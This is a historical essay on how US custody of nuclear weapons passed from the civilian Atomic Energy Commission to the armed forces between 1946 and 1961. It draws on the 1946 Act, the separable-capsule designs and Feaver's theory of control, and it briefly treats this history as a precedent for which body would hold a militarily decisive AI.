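# Civilian and military custody of nuclear weapons as a precedent for control of AI

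## What do "custody" and "control" of a nuclear weapon mean?

Custody of a nuclear weapon is physical possession of it and responsibility for guarding, maintaining and accounting for it. In the United States, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the whole stockpile from the Army in the last weeks of 1946. The armed forces soon asked for it back, and they got it in stages between 1950 and 1967. The right to order a nuclear attack was separate from custody and stayed with the president throughout, although from the mid-1950s presidents delegated some of it in advance to senior commanders.

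Under this arrangement, bombers could be sent overseas without atomic bombs, as happened in the summer of 1948. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on 24 June, President Truman ordered B-29 bombers to Europe. Some sixty of them landed at three British air bases on 17 and 18 July, according to Butler (2020), in *History of Bombers in Europe*, but no atomic bombs went with them. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret Pentagon account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), summarizes the situation: "The delivery vehicles were now overseas, the weapons were in the States." Truman thought he could ship the bombs later, writes the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*. That same July, the Secretary of Defense asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the stockpile,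 and he refused.

### Possession, permission and ability

"Controlling" a nuclear weapon can mean having custody of it, use authority over it, or the physical ability to use it. Use authority is the recognised right to order the weapon used, whoever holds it. Physical ability to use is being able to fire it, with or without permission. An infantryman has custody of his rifle and can fire it, but he waits for someone else's order. With a nuclear weapon, a different party can have each of the three.

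At Site Baker, a permanent storage site for stockpiled bombs, custody, authority and physical ability were held by different parties. Around 1950, eleven employees of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worked there beside about 500 military personnel, who included two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each and some 200 guards. The AEC had custody of the bombs and the president had the authority to use them, but the soldiers had most of the physical ability, because they knew how to assemble the bombs, guarded the site and far outnumbered the civilians. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls that the AEC's custodian at such sites was a fairly junior civil servant with the standing of a "resident guest" on a military base. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the bombs' electrical systems.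 To use a bomb without permission, the military would first have had to get its fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, from that custodian.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, deals only with possession of nuclear weapons. It let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Lawyers and officials often cite the act as the legal basis of the president's power to launch them, but it does not address their use, according to the entry "US Atomic Energy Act of 1946" in *The President and the Bomb*, an online archive on presidential nuclear authority.

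Custody is itself a bundle of jobs. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, glosses it as "the physical and legal possession" of the bombs, and the two halves of that phrase can drift apart. In May 1948 the military's negotiators listed what a custodian would have to do:

- account for weapons and components
- protect them in storage
- inspect them routinely
- repair them where the custodian was able to
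- make them available for training
- make them available to scientists who wanted to study and improve them

By 1950 military technicians were doing much of this work under AEC supervision because the AEC was short of staff. The commission kept the legal responsibility, and with it the power to withhold a weapon until the president ordered its release. A year later at least one commissioner thought AEC custody "an empty concept". That seems too harsh, since a bomb could not then work without a part that the AEC held, though it fairly described who handled the hardware from day to day.

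"Civilian control" means that one or more officials who are not serving officers make the final decision. The National Security Act of 1947 put a civilian Secretary of Defense over the armed forces and barred from the post anyone who had been a regular officer on active duty in the previous ten years. A bomb transferred from the AEC to the Department of Defense therefore went from one civilian-led organisation to another. But the transfer removed the need for a second civilian body, outside the military chain of command, to act before anyone could use the weapon. Officers objected to that second body. In a 1948 memorandum, General Kenneth Nichols argued that authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight, and that a function with two masters invited failure through confusion, even if nobody was negligent.

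### Capsules and sealed pits

Divided custody depended on the design of the early bombs. In April 1947 the United States had about thirteen, none assembled, so possessing the stockpile meant possessing parts. In an implosion bomb, the type that soon made up most of the arsenal, a large sphere of high explosive surrounds a hollow metal shell called the pit. When the explosive detonates, it squeezes the fissile material at the centre into a critical mass, which can sustain a chain reaction. In the early designs that material travelled separately, in a removable capsule that the crew placed inside the pit when preparing for an attack. Without the capsule, a bomb's chemical explosive could still detonate, but the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion.

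Designers separated the parts so that no critical mass would form if fire or a crash set off the explosive, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Stevens calls this protection absolute except against deliberate, unauthorised human action. The Mark 4 bomb entered the stockpile in 1949, and aircrews completed its final assembly in the bomb bay after take-off. Later bombs such as the Mark 5 had a mechanism that inserted the capsule in flight.

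The same separation let politicians compromise over custody. In 1950 Truman let the armed forces store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the capsules in the United States, and fast transport aircraft could carry them to the bombers. The military then had nearly all of each bomb but could not cause a nuclear explosion with it. In 1955 the AEC still had custody of the most powerful weapons at military bases, and a joint agreement forbade anyone to insert an active capsule in one of them unless the AEC's custodian approved and was present.

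Advances of the mid-1950s closed this gap. In a boosted weapon, first tested in 1955, small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, fuse as the bomb begins to explode. The fusion releases a burst of neutrons, which split far more of the fissile material. Boosted weapons could be smaller and lighter for the same yield, but the core became much harder to separate mechanically, and in some designs this was impossible. The factory now sealed the fissile core permanently inside its shell of explosive, so engineers call this a sealed-pit weapon. The batteries in early 1950s bombs had needed charging and lasted less than a month after installation, so crews fitted them only when preparing for a strike. Newer batteries stayed inert until an electrical pulse activated them, and could be left inside the weapon indefinitely. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb", because it needed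 about as much attention as a piece of wood. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an air-defence missile, went into production in 1957.

A sealed-pit weapon contains everything it needs to detonate throughout its time in storage, so a civilian agency could hold either the whole weapon or none of it. If the agency held the whole weapon, the forces had nothing to load in an emergency.

Wellerstein cautions against concluding that engineering settled the custody dispute. He argues that the designs could have reflected civilian custody had it been the main concern, and that their move away from separable parts was partly a result of changes already under way. The timing supports his argument, since Truman agreed in September 1952 that the Department of Defense should have custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness required, more than four years before the first sealed-pit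 warhead.

### The American bodies

Five full-time civilian commissioners ran the AEC, which made the weapons as well as storing them. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, fought hard to keep the weapons in the commission's custody. Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses. The committee later took a close interest in how the military looked after its own weapons, and the Pentagon's history has a chapter on it titled "Watch Dog".

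The most senior military body was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They told the Secretary of Defense how many weapons the forces needed and where, and they pressed for custody for most of the period. Two lesser-known organisations dealt with the AEC directly. The Military Liaison Committee carried policy questions between the commission and the services. Congress had created it because Senator Arthur Vandenberg did not want "a single closed door" between the AEC and the military. From 1948 it had a civilian chairman and two members from each service. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project did the practical work. It was founded at the start of 1947 under General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime project to build the bomb. It trained assembly teams and provided the soldiers at sites like Baker, and by 1950 it had some 1,500 trained people. That number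 mattered in the custody dispute because one of the AEC's main reasons for keeping the bombs had been that soldiers could not maintain them.

### Always and never

These quarrels reflected a problem that exists whoever has custody of the weapons. Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate order comes, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. Specialists call this the always/never problem, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, for far more civilian control than conventional weapons require, and call the three together a trilemma.

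Keeping the capsules separate was a very good way to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions ("never"), but a rather poor way to ensure that weapons were ready when needed ("always"). A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in authorising the AEC to hand over its weapons and in notifying its custodians. Sealed pits made the weapons ready for use, but safety from accidental nuclear explosion became a matter of probability. For the earliest sealed-pit weapons, the military's requirements allowed a chance of between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. The standard was later tightened to one in a million for each exposure to an accident.

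Even the looser figures were hard to guarantee. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might give a nuclear yield if their explosive detonated at an unlucky point. The finding cast doubt on four weapon systems that had been in service since 1958. The laboratory ran 35 small underground experiments to find out which were dangerous, then modified one weapon. In 1966 a bomb of the modified type fell from a crashing B-52 at Palomares in Spain. Its explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely if the laboratory had not modified the design.

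Preventing accidents is an engineering problem whoever has custody. Custody matters more for the other half of "never", the risk that somebody uses a weapon without a valid order. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver (1992) distinguished two ways of handling that risk. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means of use, so the military cannot fire without them. Under delegative control, the military holds usable weapons and civilians trust it to obey. AEC custody of the capsules was a form of assertive control. Control was delegative when commanders had complete weapons and only discipline prevented unauthorized use.

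Feaver's distinction overlaps with custody but is not the same. With a coded lock, the military can hold the weapon while someone else holds the code needed to use it. By contrast, a commander given permission to launch in advance must, as Feaver and Geers point out, have everything needed to issue a launch order, and could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes nuclear states shifting "back and forth" between the two postures over time, and Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* suggests that some may shift during a single crisis.

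### Why the history interests people who think about AI

The American dispute is probably the best-documented case of a democracy deciding who should hold a weapon of overwhelming power and later changing that decision. A militarily decisive AI, meaning a system or set of systems that would give its holder a winning advantage over any rival armed force, would raise the same problem. It might even be separable into parts, as the early bombs were, since model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, do nothing without computing power to run them, and different bodies could hold each. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons addresses other questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), for instance, examines how AI may distort the information behind a launch decision. Feaver and Geers take a closer approach by applying the lessons of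 advance permission for nuclear use to cyber conflict. They find that the fit is partial, because the United States prepared for nuclear war without fighting one after 1945 but is under some form of cyber attack almost all the time. The nuclear comparison would be weaker in a similar way for an AI system in daily use. The question is whether, despite that difference, we can infer from the nuclear record who would hold a militarily decisive AI, civilians or the armed forces, and how much that would affect who could use it.

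## Why did Congress give the bomb to a civilian commission in 1946?

In the autumn of 1945 the Army ran the American bomb programme through the Manhattan Project, and the War Department wanted a peacetime successor in which officers could hold the top posts. Congress rejected that plan after about ten months of argument. The scientists who had built the bomb did most to defeat it, though many of them cared more about freedom of research than about who guarded the weapons. The law Congress passed gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) custody of every bomb, but let the president order them returned to the armed forces.

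### The May-Johnson bill

Officials began planning for postwar control of atomic energy before the bomb was used. In 1944 Vannevar Bush, the civilian who directed the government's wartime atomic research, proposed to President Roosevelt a postwar commission run by experts rather than politicians or military officers, according to William Lanouette's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons* in Arms Control Today. In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic policy. Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and the attorney William Marbury, who both worked for the War Department, drafted a bill for the committee.

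The Interim Committee discussed this draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the first test explosion. The draft reserved four of the commission's nine seats for officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. The minutes (Interim Committee, 1945) record a "divergence of view" on military membership. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians. Royall wanted strong military representation, partly because the field was mostly military and partly because he thought it would lead Congress to act faster. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought some members should have military experience but need not represent the services. George Harrison, who chaired the meeting, suggested that a separate military board would adequately protect the services' interests if the president could also turn the whole field over to the military in a war or a threatened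 emergency.

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill in October, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. It provided for a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy. Serving officers could sit on the board and could also fill both full-time posts, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The full-time posts were more important. Groves had argued in July that the administrator should follow the commission's general rules without needing its approval for individual decisions. Under that plan, a serving general could have run the enterprise from day to day, much as Groves was already doing.

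Opponents were only partly right to call this a military bill. The Army helped draft it and endorsed it, according to *The President and the Bomb*. But the four committee members who discussed the draft in July were all civilians, and even that version gave civilians five of the nine seats. Bush and Conant testified for the bill although they had wanted a wholly civilian commission. Three of the project's most eminent physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, thought it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history.

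Project scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, made a stronger complaint. They told Congress that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else, and that security rules could hide decisions from people who might criticise them. Both objections would have applied equally to a commission with no military officers.

### The scientists' campaign and the McMahon bill

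May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, at first allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, with witnesses close to the War Department. The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress. Scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. They found allies with far more members, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation.

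May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and a younger physicist, Herbert Anderson, testified that the bill was strict enough to keep young scientists out of the field. Some of their colleagues talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, and the House committee began to overhaul the bill amid many protests. Truman then withdrew his support. One of his senior officials, John Snyder, had advised him that the bill did too little for research into peaceful uses.

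The initiative passed to the Senate, where Brien McMahon of Connecticut had secured the chair of a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy. Its members spent much of November and December learning physics, with Condon as their adviser. Groves refused to give Congress classified information about the bomb, even though Congress was being asked to legislate on it. His refusal unintentionally helped the case for civilian control by showing legislators what continued Army control might be like.

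McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. It proposed that five full-time civilian commissioners control the production of fissile material and make and store the weapons. Groves disliked nearly all of this. *The Manhattan Project* lists his objections: the security provisions were weak, the military had too small a part, full-time posts would attract less eminent people than part-time ones, and civilians would hold the bombs.

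The committee argued until April. Its members agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists kept telling them there was no secret to keep. So the question became, in the words of TIME's *The Congress*, "who should do the guarding, civilians or the military?" In March McMahon warned in a national radio broadcast that Army control would bring a "militaristic oligarchy". Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed the compromise, an amendment that created the Military Liaison Committee.

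Vandenberg's amendment gave the services no vote on the commission, but it required the AEC to consult the liaison committee on everything the committee considered relevant to military applications, including the storage of bombs. If the committee objected to something the AEC did or failed to do, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. Formally, the committee could only advise and appeal, but Arms Control Today describes it as soon dominating the commissioners' discussions of weapons policy.

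After that the bill moved quickly. The Senate debated it for just over two hours on 1 June 1946 and passed it by voice vote. TIME reported that Vandenberg called it "a formula against world devastation". The House passed an amended version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and negotiators from the two chambers then removed most of the substantive amendments. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August.

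### The case for civilians and the case for the Army

People supported civilian control for different reasons. *A Law Is Passed* (Miller, 1948) surveys them in a passage quoted at length in the Pentagon's history. Many saw "a simple choice between war and peace". They feared that officers would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, or "just another tool", as a Los Alamos official puts it in *Why doesn't Los Alamos belong to the U.S. Department of Defense?* (Bartman, 2024). The events of August 1945 gave this fear some support. According to Arms Control Today, Truman later acknowledged that he had not authorised the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Army had the bombs and went ahead with its operation until 10 August, when Truman first stepped in decisively and ordered that nobody use a third bomb without his explicit permission. His order dealt with the danger by changing who could authorise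 an attack, while the bombs stayed with the Army for another sixteen months.

For many scientists the issue was freedom to work. Miller described their fear of arbitrary decisions and of an "uncomprehending bureaucracy". The May-Johnson commission would have had sole custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information, with fines of up to $100,000 and prison terms for people who shared what they knew. According to the Nuclear Museum, Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who helped the scientists there, argued that the government should not back a bill that prescribed how best to do research. Freedom of research was a strong argument against the May-Johnson bill, but it had little to do with who should guard finished bombs. Conant had already suggested in July 1945 that university laboratories be free to work below a measurable threshold. Congress later put a similar rule in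 the Act, letting others own research facilities too small to produce a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time.

Miller wrote that "a few historically-minded souls" argued from democratic tradition that the armed forces, with their authoritarian training, would not respond well enough to the public will. The Constitution already put a civilian president in command of those forces, so tradition alone did not require a separate agency. A more practical reason for one was that legislators could not easily monitor a secret programme inside the Army, as Groves's silence before Congress had shown.

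The scientists also hoped for international control of atomic energy and insisted that other countries would cooperate only with a civilian programme. But the Act forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Under that restriction, foreign governments had little reason to care whether civilians or the military ran the programme.

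In favor of military control, the Army could point to the Manhattan Project, which had produced working bombs within about three years of the Army's taking charge. The Pentagon's history calls this success spectacular but adds that the project ran autonomously. The project had priority for money and people, and one general ran it with wide discretion, so its success is poor evidence of how the services would manage a stockpile in peacetime.

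Officers also argued that the armed forces must be able to get at the bombs immediately. They made this case most fully after the Act had passed. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, then chairman of the liaison committee, wrote to the AEC that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. The argument was weaker in 1946 than it later became, because the country had perhaps a dozen bombs, all of them in pieces, and could not have struck at an hour's notice whoever held them.

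The demand for a single line of command, which General Nichols later put bluntly, was a response to a real drawback of the civilian plan. Two organisations would have to work together, perhaps in the first hours of a war, before a bomber could carry an atomic bomb. Congress accepted this drawback but left the president free to remove it.

### What the Act did

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made fissile material a state monopoly. The AEC owned all of it, including any that private parties had already produced, for which they received compensation. Others could hold small amounts for research or medicine with the commission's permission, but never enough for a weapon. The Act revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. It also required the president to transfer "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to the commission, which he did by executive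 order. From then on, the AEC could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year.

The Act let the AEC use private companies to produce fissile material in plants that the commission owned, either by continuing the Manhattan Project's contracts or by signing new ones. A contractor had to accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any of the work. It earned a fee but did not own the plant or the plutonium, whereas the companies that build today's most capable AI models generally own those models.

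The scientists did much worse on secrecy than they had hoped. McMahon's first version had stressed research and openness, but late changes added heavy punishments, as The President and the Bomb points out. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. A physicist's new result could therefore be secret from the moment of discovery, even if no official had classified it. The FBI had to investigate the background of anyone given access. The scientists had protested against fines and prison terms in the May-Johnson bill, but the Act allowed even the death penalty, though only if the offender meant to injure the United States and a jury recommended it. The lesser penalties also depended on intent or on reason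 to expect harm.

The AEC also included military officers, and the director of its Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. The McMahon Act and the May-Johnson bill differed more over whether soldiers could ever be in charge than over whether they would take part.

### Section 6

The Act's most important provision for custody was a sentence in section 6. It let the president direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver fissile material or weapons to the armed forces, in whatever quantities and for whatever use he thought necessary for national defence. He could also authorise the forces to make atomic weapons themselves. Congress attached no conditions. The president did not need the commissioners' agreement or a declared emergency, he did not have to notify Congress first, and the forces did not have to return the weapons.

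Congress set much stricter rules for civilian industry than for the president, who could transfer the entire stockpile to the Air Force with fewer legal steps. Before the AEC could license a new industrial use of atomic energy, such as selling atomic power, section 7 required a report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects, followed by a wait of ninety days while Congress was in session.

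There was a good reason to give the president some power to order bombs transferred to the military. He could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so without section 6, three of the five might have lawfully refused bombs to an elected commander-in-chief in the middle of a war. Congress could have met that danger with a narrower clause, limited to emergencies or subject to its later approval. As written, section 6 left the weapons in civilian custody unless the president ordered otherwise. This preserved civilian control in the sense that no officer could take the weapons on his own authority, but the commission, despite its independence, could not keep them if the president ordered their transfer.

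This also moved the fight over custody from Congress to the White House. The services had lost in Congress, where they had faced scientists, women's organisations, unions and a suspicious Senate committee. To get the bombs back, they now had to persuade only the president, and they could do so in private, citing secret military plans. Truman refused in 1948 but began to give way in 1950, and he and his successors could transfer the stockpile to the military without asking Congress to repeal anything. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it left the custody provisions largely unchanged.

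## How did the armed forces come to hold the weapons by 1967?

The armed forces got the weapons through a series of presidential orders. Truman refused to hand them over in 1948, but he gave the armed forces bombs without their nuclear capsules in 1950 and nine complete bombs in 1951. Eisenhower gave them most of the stockpile. The AEC handed over the rest in 1967 at its own suggestion, because keeping it no longer served any purpose. The 1978 history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) is still the fullest account of these steps, though it covers the Pentagon's side in more detail than the AEC's.

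### The 1948 dispute

The services began asking for the bombs back almost as soon as they lost custody of them. General Groves suggested that the AEC and the Secretary of Defense ask the president to transfer the whole stockpile. In November 1947 Lilienthal told an admiral on the Military Liaison Committee that quick access would do the forces little good, since they had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining the bombs. An AEC study in February 1948 concluded that the commission should keep custody and reopen the question in a year. The services could answer these technical arguments by training more people.

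In the last week of May 1948 the two sides met in New Mexico. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued for the scientists that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection and testing, and that skilled people doing this work would also notice ways to improve the design. He did not believe soldiers could learn to do it. He wanted civilians to keep the bombs and both sides to work out a fast procedure for handing them over in an emergency.

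General Nichols, who now ran the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, replied the next day. Besides his demand for a single line of command, he argued that crews could rely on a bomb only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it themselves. He added that planners needed to know where every weapon was and what condition it was in. Donald Carpenter, a former arms-company executive who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, suggested what he thought was a compromise. He argued that the military had shown it could do everything except the research, so it could take the bombs and give AEC scientists access to them. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas.

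The military's claim that it needed the bombs for immediate use was still weak in 1948, because assembly took much longer than a handover would have. War planners that spring could count on two assembly teams, each able to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, 1975). The head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, expected to need up to five days to launch a single bomber with an atomic bomb and up to thirty before a full group could attack. Nichols's point about familiarity was better, since the country plainly needed more soldiers who knew the weapon, but soldiers could train on bombs the AEC held and were already doing so.

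James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, took the matter to Truman on 21 July, four weeks into the Berlin blockade. He repeated Nichols's two arguments and added that the forces could store the bombs where they would need them, and that the people who used the bombs would help to improve them. Lilienthal answered that the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political consequences, so custody was a question of national policy for the president himself. His journals show that he also objected because he thought the military was "crazy-eager" to use the bomb, in Wellerstein's paraphrase.

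Wellerstein (2025) recounts from Lilienthal's diary how the military's own arguments then strengthened Lilienthal's case. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take on the road, where they learn what customers dislike. Truman told him, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, who had helped to draft the May-Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which he said made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

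Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused. In his formal reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the general world situation. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman told him that the coming election had also influenced the decision and that they could reconsider it afterwards. A week before the meeting, Truman had said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. He also had little reason to trust the services' discipline. In May he had reprimanded each of the Joint Chiefs in writing for ignoring instructions, and his budget director, James Webb, later described the services to Lilienthal as "competing, jealous, insubordinate".

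The remark about the lieutenant-colonel concerned who could order the bomb's use, and Forrestal replied that the military did not intend to limit the president's freedom to decide. Truman could have kept that power and still handed over the bombs, as he and Eisenhower later did. His refusal makes sense only if he thought that an officer who had a bomb might use it without authorization. Electoral politics cannot have been his whole motive, because in April 1949, five months after winning the election, he told the AEC's scientific advisers that his decision would stand as long as he was in office.

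### Empty bombs, then complete ones

The heads of the three services responded to the refusal by ordering the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take over the entire stockpile if the president ever allowed it. By 1950 soldiers did the routine work at every storage site, and the commission had no plan for running the sites without them. Bradbury's objection was now much weaker. Lilienthal had also left the commission, and in March 1950 the commission itself proposed to give the Department of Defense the non-nuclear parts of the stockpile. The department's chief lawyer advised that section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act clearly allowed this.

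On 14 June 1950 Truman transferred 90 Mark 4 bombs without capsules for training. North Korea invaded the South eleven days later, and the Joint Chiefs asked to store more such bombs in Britain. The Pentagon's history dates the AEC's discussion of this request to 10 June, but this is probably a slip for 10 July, because it gives the war as the reason for the request. Wainstein and colleagues report that 89 sets of non-nuclear parts were in Britain by the end of July. Others soon went to Guam and to aircraft carriers. In January 1952 Truman approved storage at American bases in French Morocco, on the understanding that nobody would tell the French.

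The first complete bombs left AEC custody in 1951. In March, Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, told the Military Liaison Committee that AEC custody was an empty concept. Soon afterwards he discovered that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. By the time Truman met him on 6 April, the president had already decided to grant the Joint Chiefs' request. Truman assigned nine bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who acted as the president's personal representative. The Air Force moved them to Guam in late June.

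Dean saw this as the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve, according to a short AEC history of custody attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). He did get the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using the bombs. But section 6 had never required the commissioners' consent to a transfer, and Truman had now shown that he might not ask their opinion either.

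The military leaders did not always try to get as much as they could. That same April, the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee jointly proposed that the forces receive a capsule for every empty bomb they held. The Joint Chiefs rejected the offer as "untimely" without explanation. They reopened the question only in December 1951, when they told the Secretary of Defense that divided responsibility for the stockpile was harming the country.

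On 10 September 1952, Truman approved *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons*, a paper that set new rules for custody. The Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons overseas, and of as many in the United States as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The AEC would keep the rest. The military would guard every storage site, including the AEC's, and AEC scientists would have access to weapons in military hands. A separate clause left the decision to use the weapons with the president. Because the paper set no figure for how many weapons readiness at home required, the military could justify holding almost any number. Defense officials soon drafted a plan to take the whole stockpile and leave the AEC responsible for technical standards, quality control and major modifications. They dropped it after the Secretary of Defense consulted the State Department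 and the AEC.

The armed forces sought custody again under Eisenhower. In May 1953 the acting Secretaries of State and Defense agreed to recommend the transfer of all completed weapons, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). In a statement to the council, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the Department of Defense called the transfer necessary for readiness. Truman had told Symington five years earlier that atomic weapons were different from others, but the department described them as "not basically different from other weapons", because each was one element of a larger system that included the aircraft and crew.

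The AEC had meanwhile offered a faster emergency handover. It estimated that a transfer order could reach the storage sites twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, answered that the AEC was assuming ideal conditions and overlooking how hard it would be to notify many people in scattered places. Wainstein and colleagues point out that Kyes was repeating Forrestal's arguments of 1948, but that the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so losing a few hours could matter much more.

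Eisenhower chose a smaller step on 20 June 1953, when he let the military have as many capsules as it had empty bombs overseas, but only where the United States could station them without another government's consent. In practice, this meant Guam and the carriers. Britain, Morocco and West Germany were added in 1954. According to the AEC's short history, Eisenhower gave the 1953 order because the empty bombs already abroad were useless unless capsules were nearby. When Truman sent those bombs out in 1950, keeping the capsules separate had been the safeguard that made the move acceptable.

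### The 600-kiloton line

By October 1954 the Department of Defense had asked for enough weapons to put about 45 per cent of the stockpile at military bases. Lewis Strauss, who had succeeded Dean, at first recommended that the weapons go to the bases but stay in AEC custody. The commission then agreed to give up custody of ordinary atomic bombs but sought to keep custody of thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which were far more powerful. In August 1955 Eisenhower settled the dispute by dividing custody according to yield. Weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could go to bases and ships but would remain in AEC custody.

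The AEC therefore had to post small detachments of civilians wherever these weapons went. The civilians kept the capsules in compartments they controlled and went along whenever the capsules were moved. They relied largely on military communications, so in a crisis, messages from the AEC would probably reach them over a network run by the people they were supposed to check.

The Joint Chiefs were complaining about the arrangement by February 1956. Crews had to put the capsule into its insertion mechanism before loading one of these bombs. A bomber that fled its base in an alert could carry the bomb but not the capsule, and would have to land before it could attack. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, told Strauss in April that the arrangement served no real purpose. He added that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what the ship carried,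 and that suitable officers would obey the AEC's rules as faithfully as civilians did.

In June 1956 the AEC accepted Wilson's solution and agreed that officers could act as its custodians on ships and in transit. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, the two sides extended the arrangement to every base with high-yield weapons. A ship's captain now answered to the AEC for the largest bombs on board and to the Navy for everything else. The commission still had legal custody, but this no longer provided the outside check it was meant to, because the captain filled both roles.

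Eisenhower removed another civilian step in April 1956, after the practice alert of the previous June had exposed delays in the handover. If the commander of continental air defence or of another major command declared a defence emergency, the military would notify the custodians, who would hand over all the AEC's finished weapons without waiting for the president's specific approval. This order changed only who held the weapons, although Eisenhower also granted some advance permission to fire in the same authorisation. According to the AEC's short history, the commission's "concerted effort" to defend civilian control ended that spring.

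In January 1959 Eisenhower approved the transfer of every weapon already at a military base, and on 26 February he ordered the AEC to hand over the high-yield ones. The commission kept only the Joint Chiefs' reserve, which was in storage. A new agreement in March 1960 tightened the rules for emergency transfers, but only for this reserve. Individual commanders could no longer trigger a transfer. Once an emergency had been declared, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order the transfer, and the AEC's custodian would release the weapons only on a signed certificate containing a code word that the AEC and the Department of Defense had chosen together.

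### The last weapons

When President Kennedy took office, less than 10 per cent of the stockpile was still in AEC custody. In May 1961 Samuel Belk, a White House aide, passed the AEC's history of weapons custody to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Belk thought the AEC wanted to keep custody "and has chosen this rather poor way of saying it".

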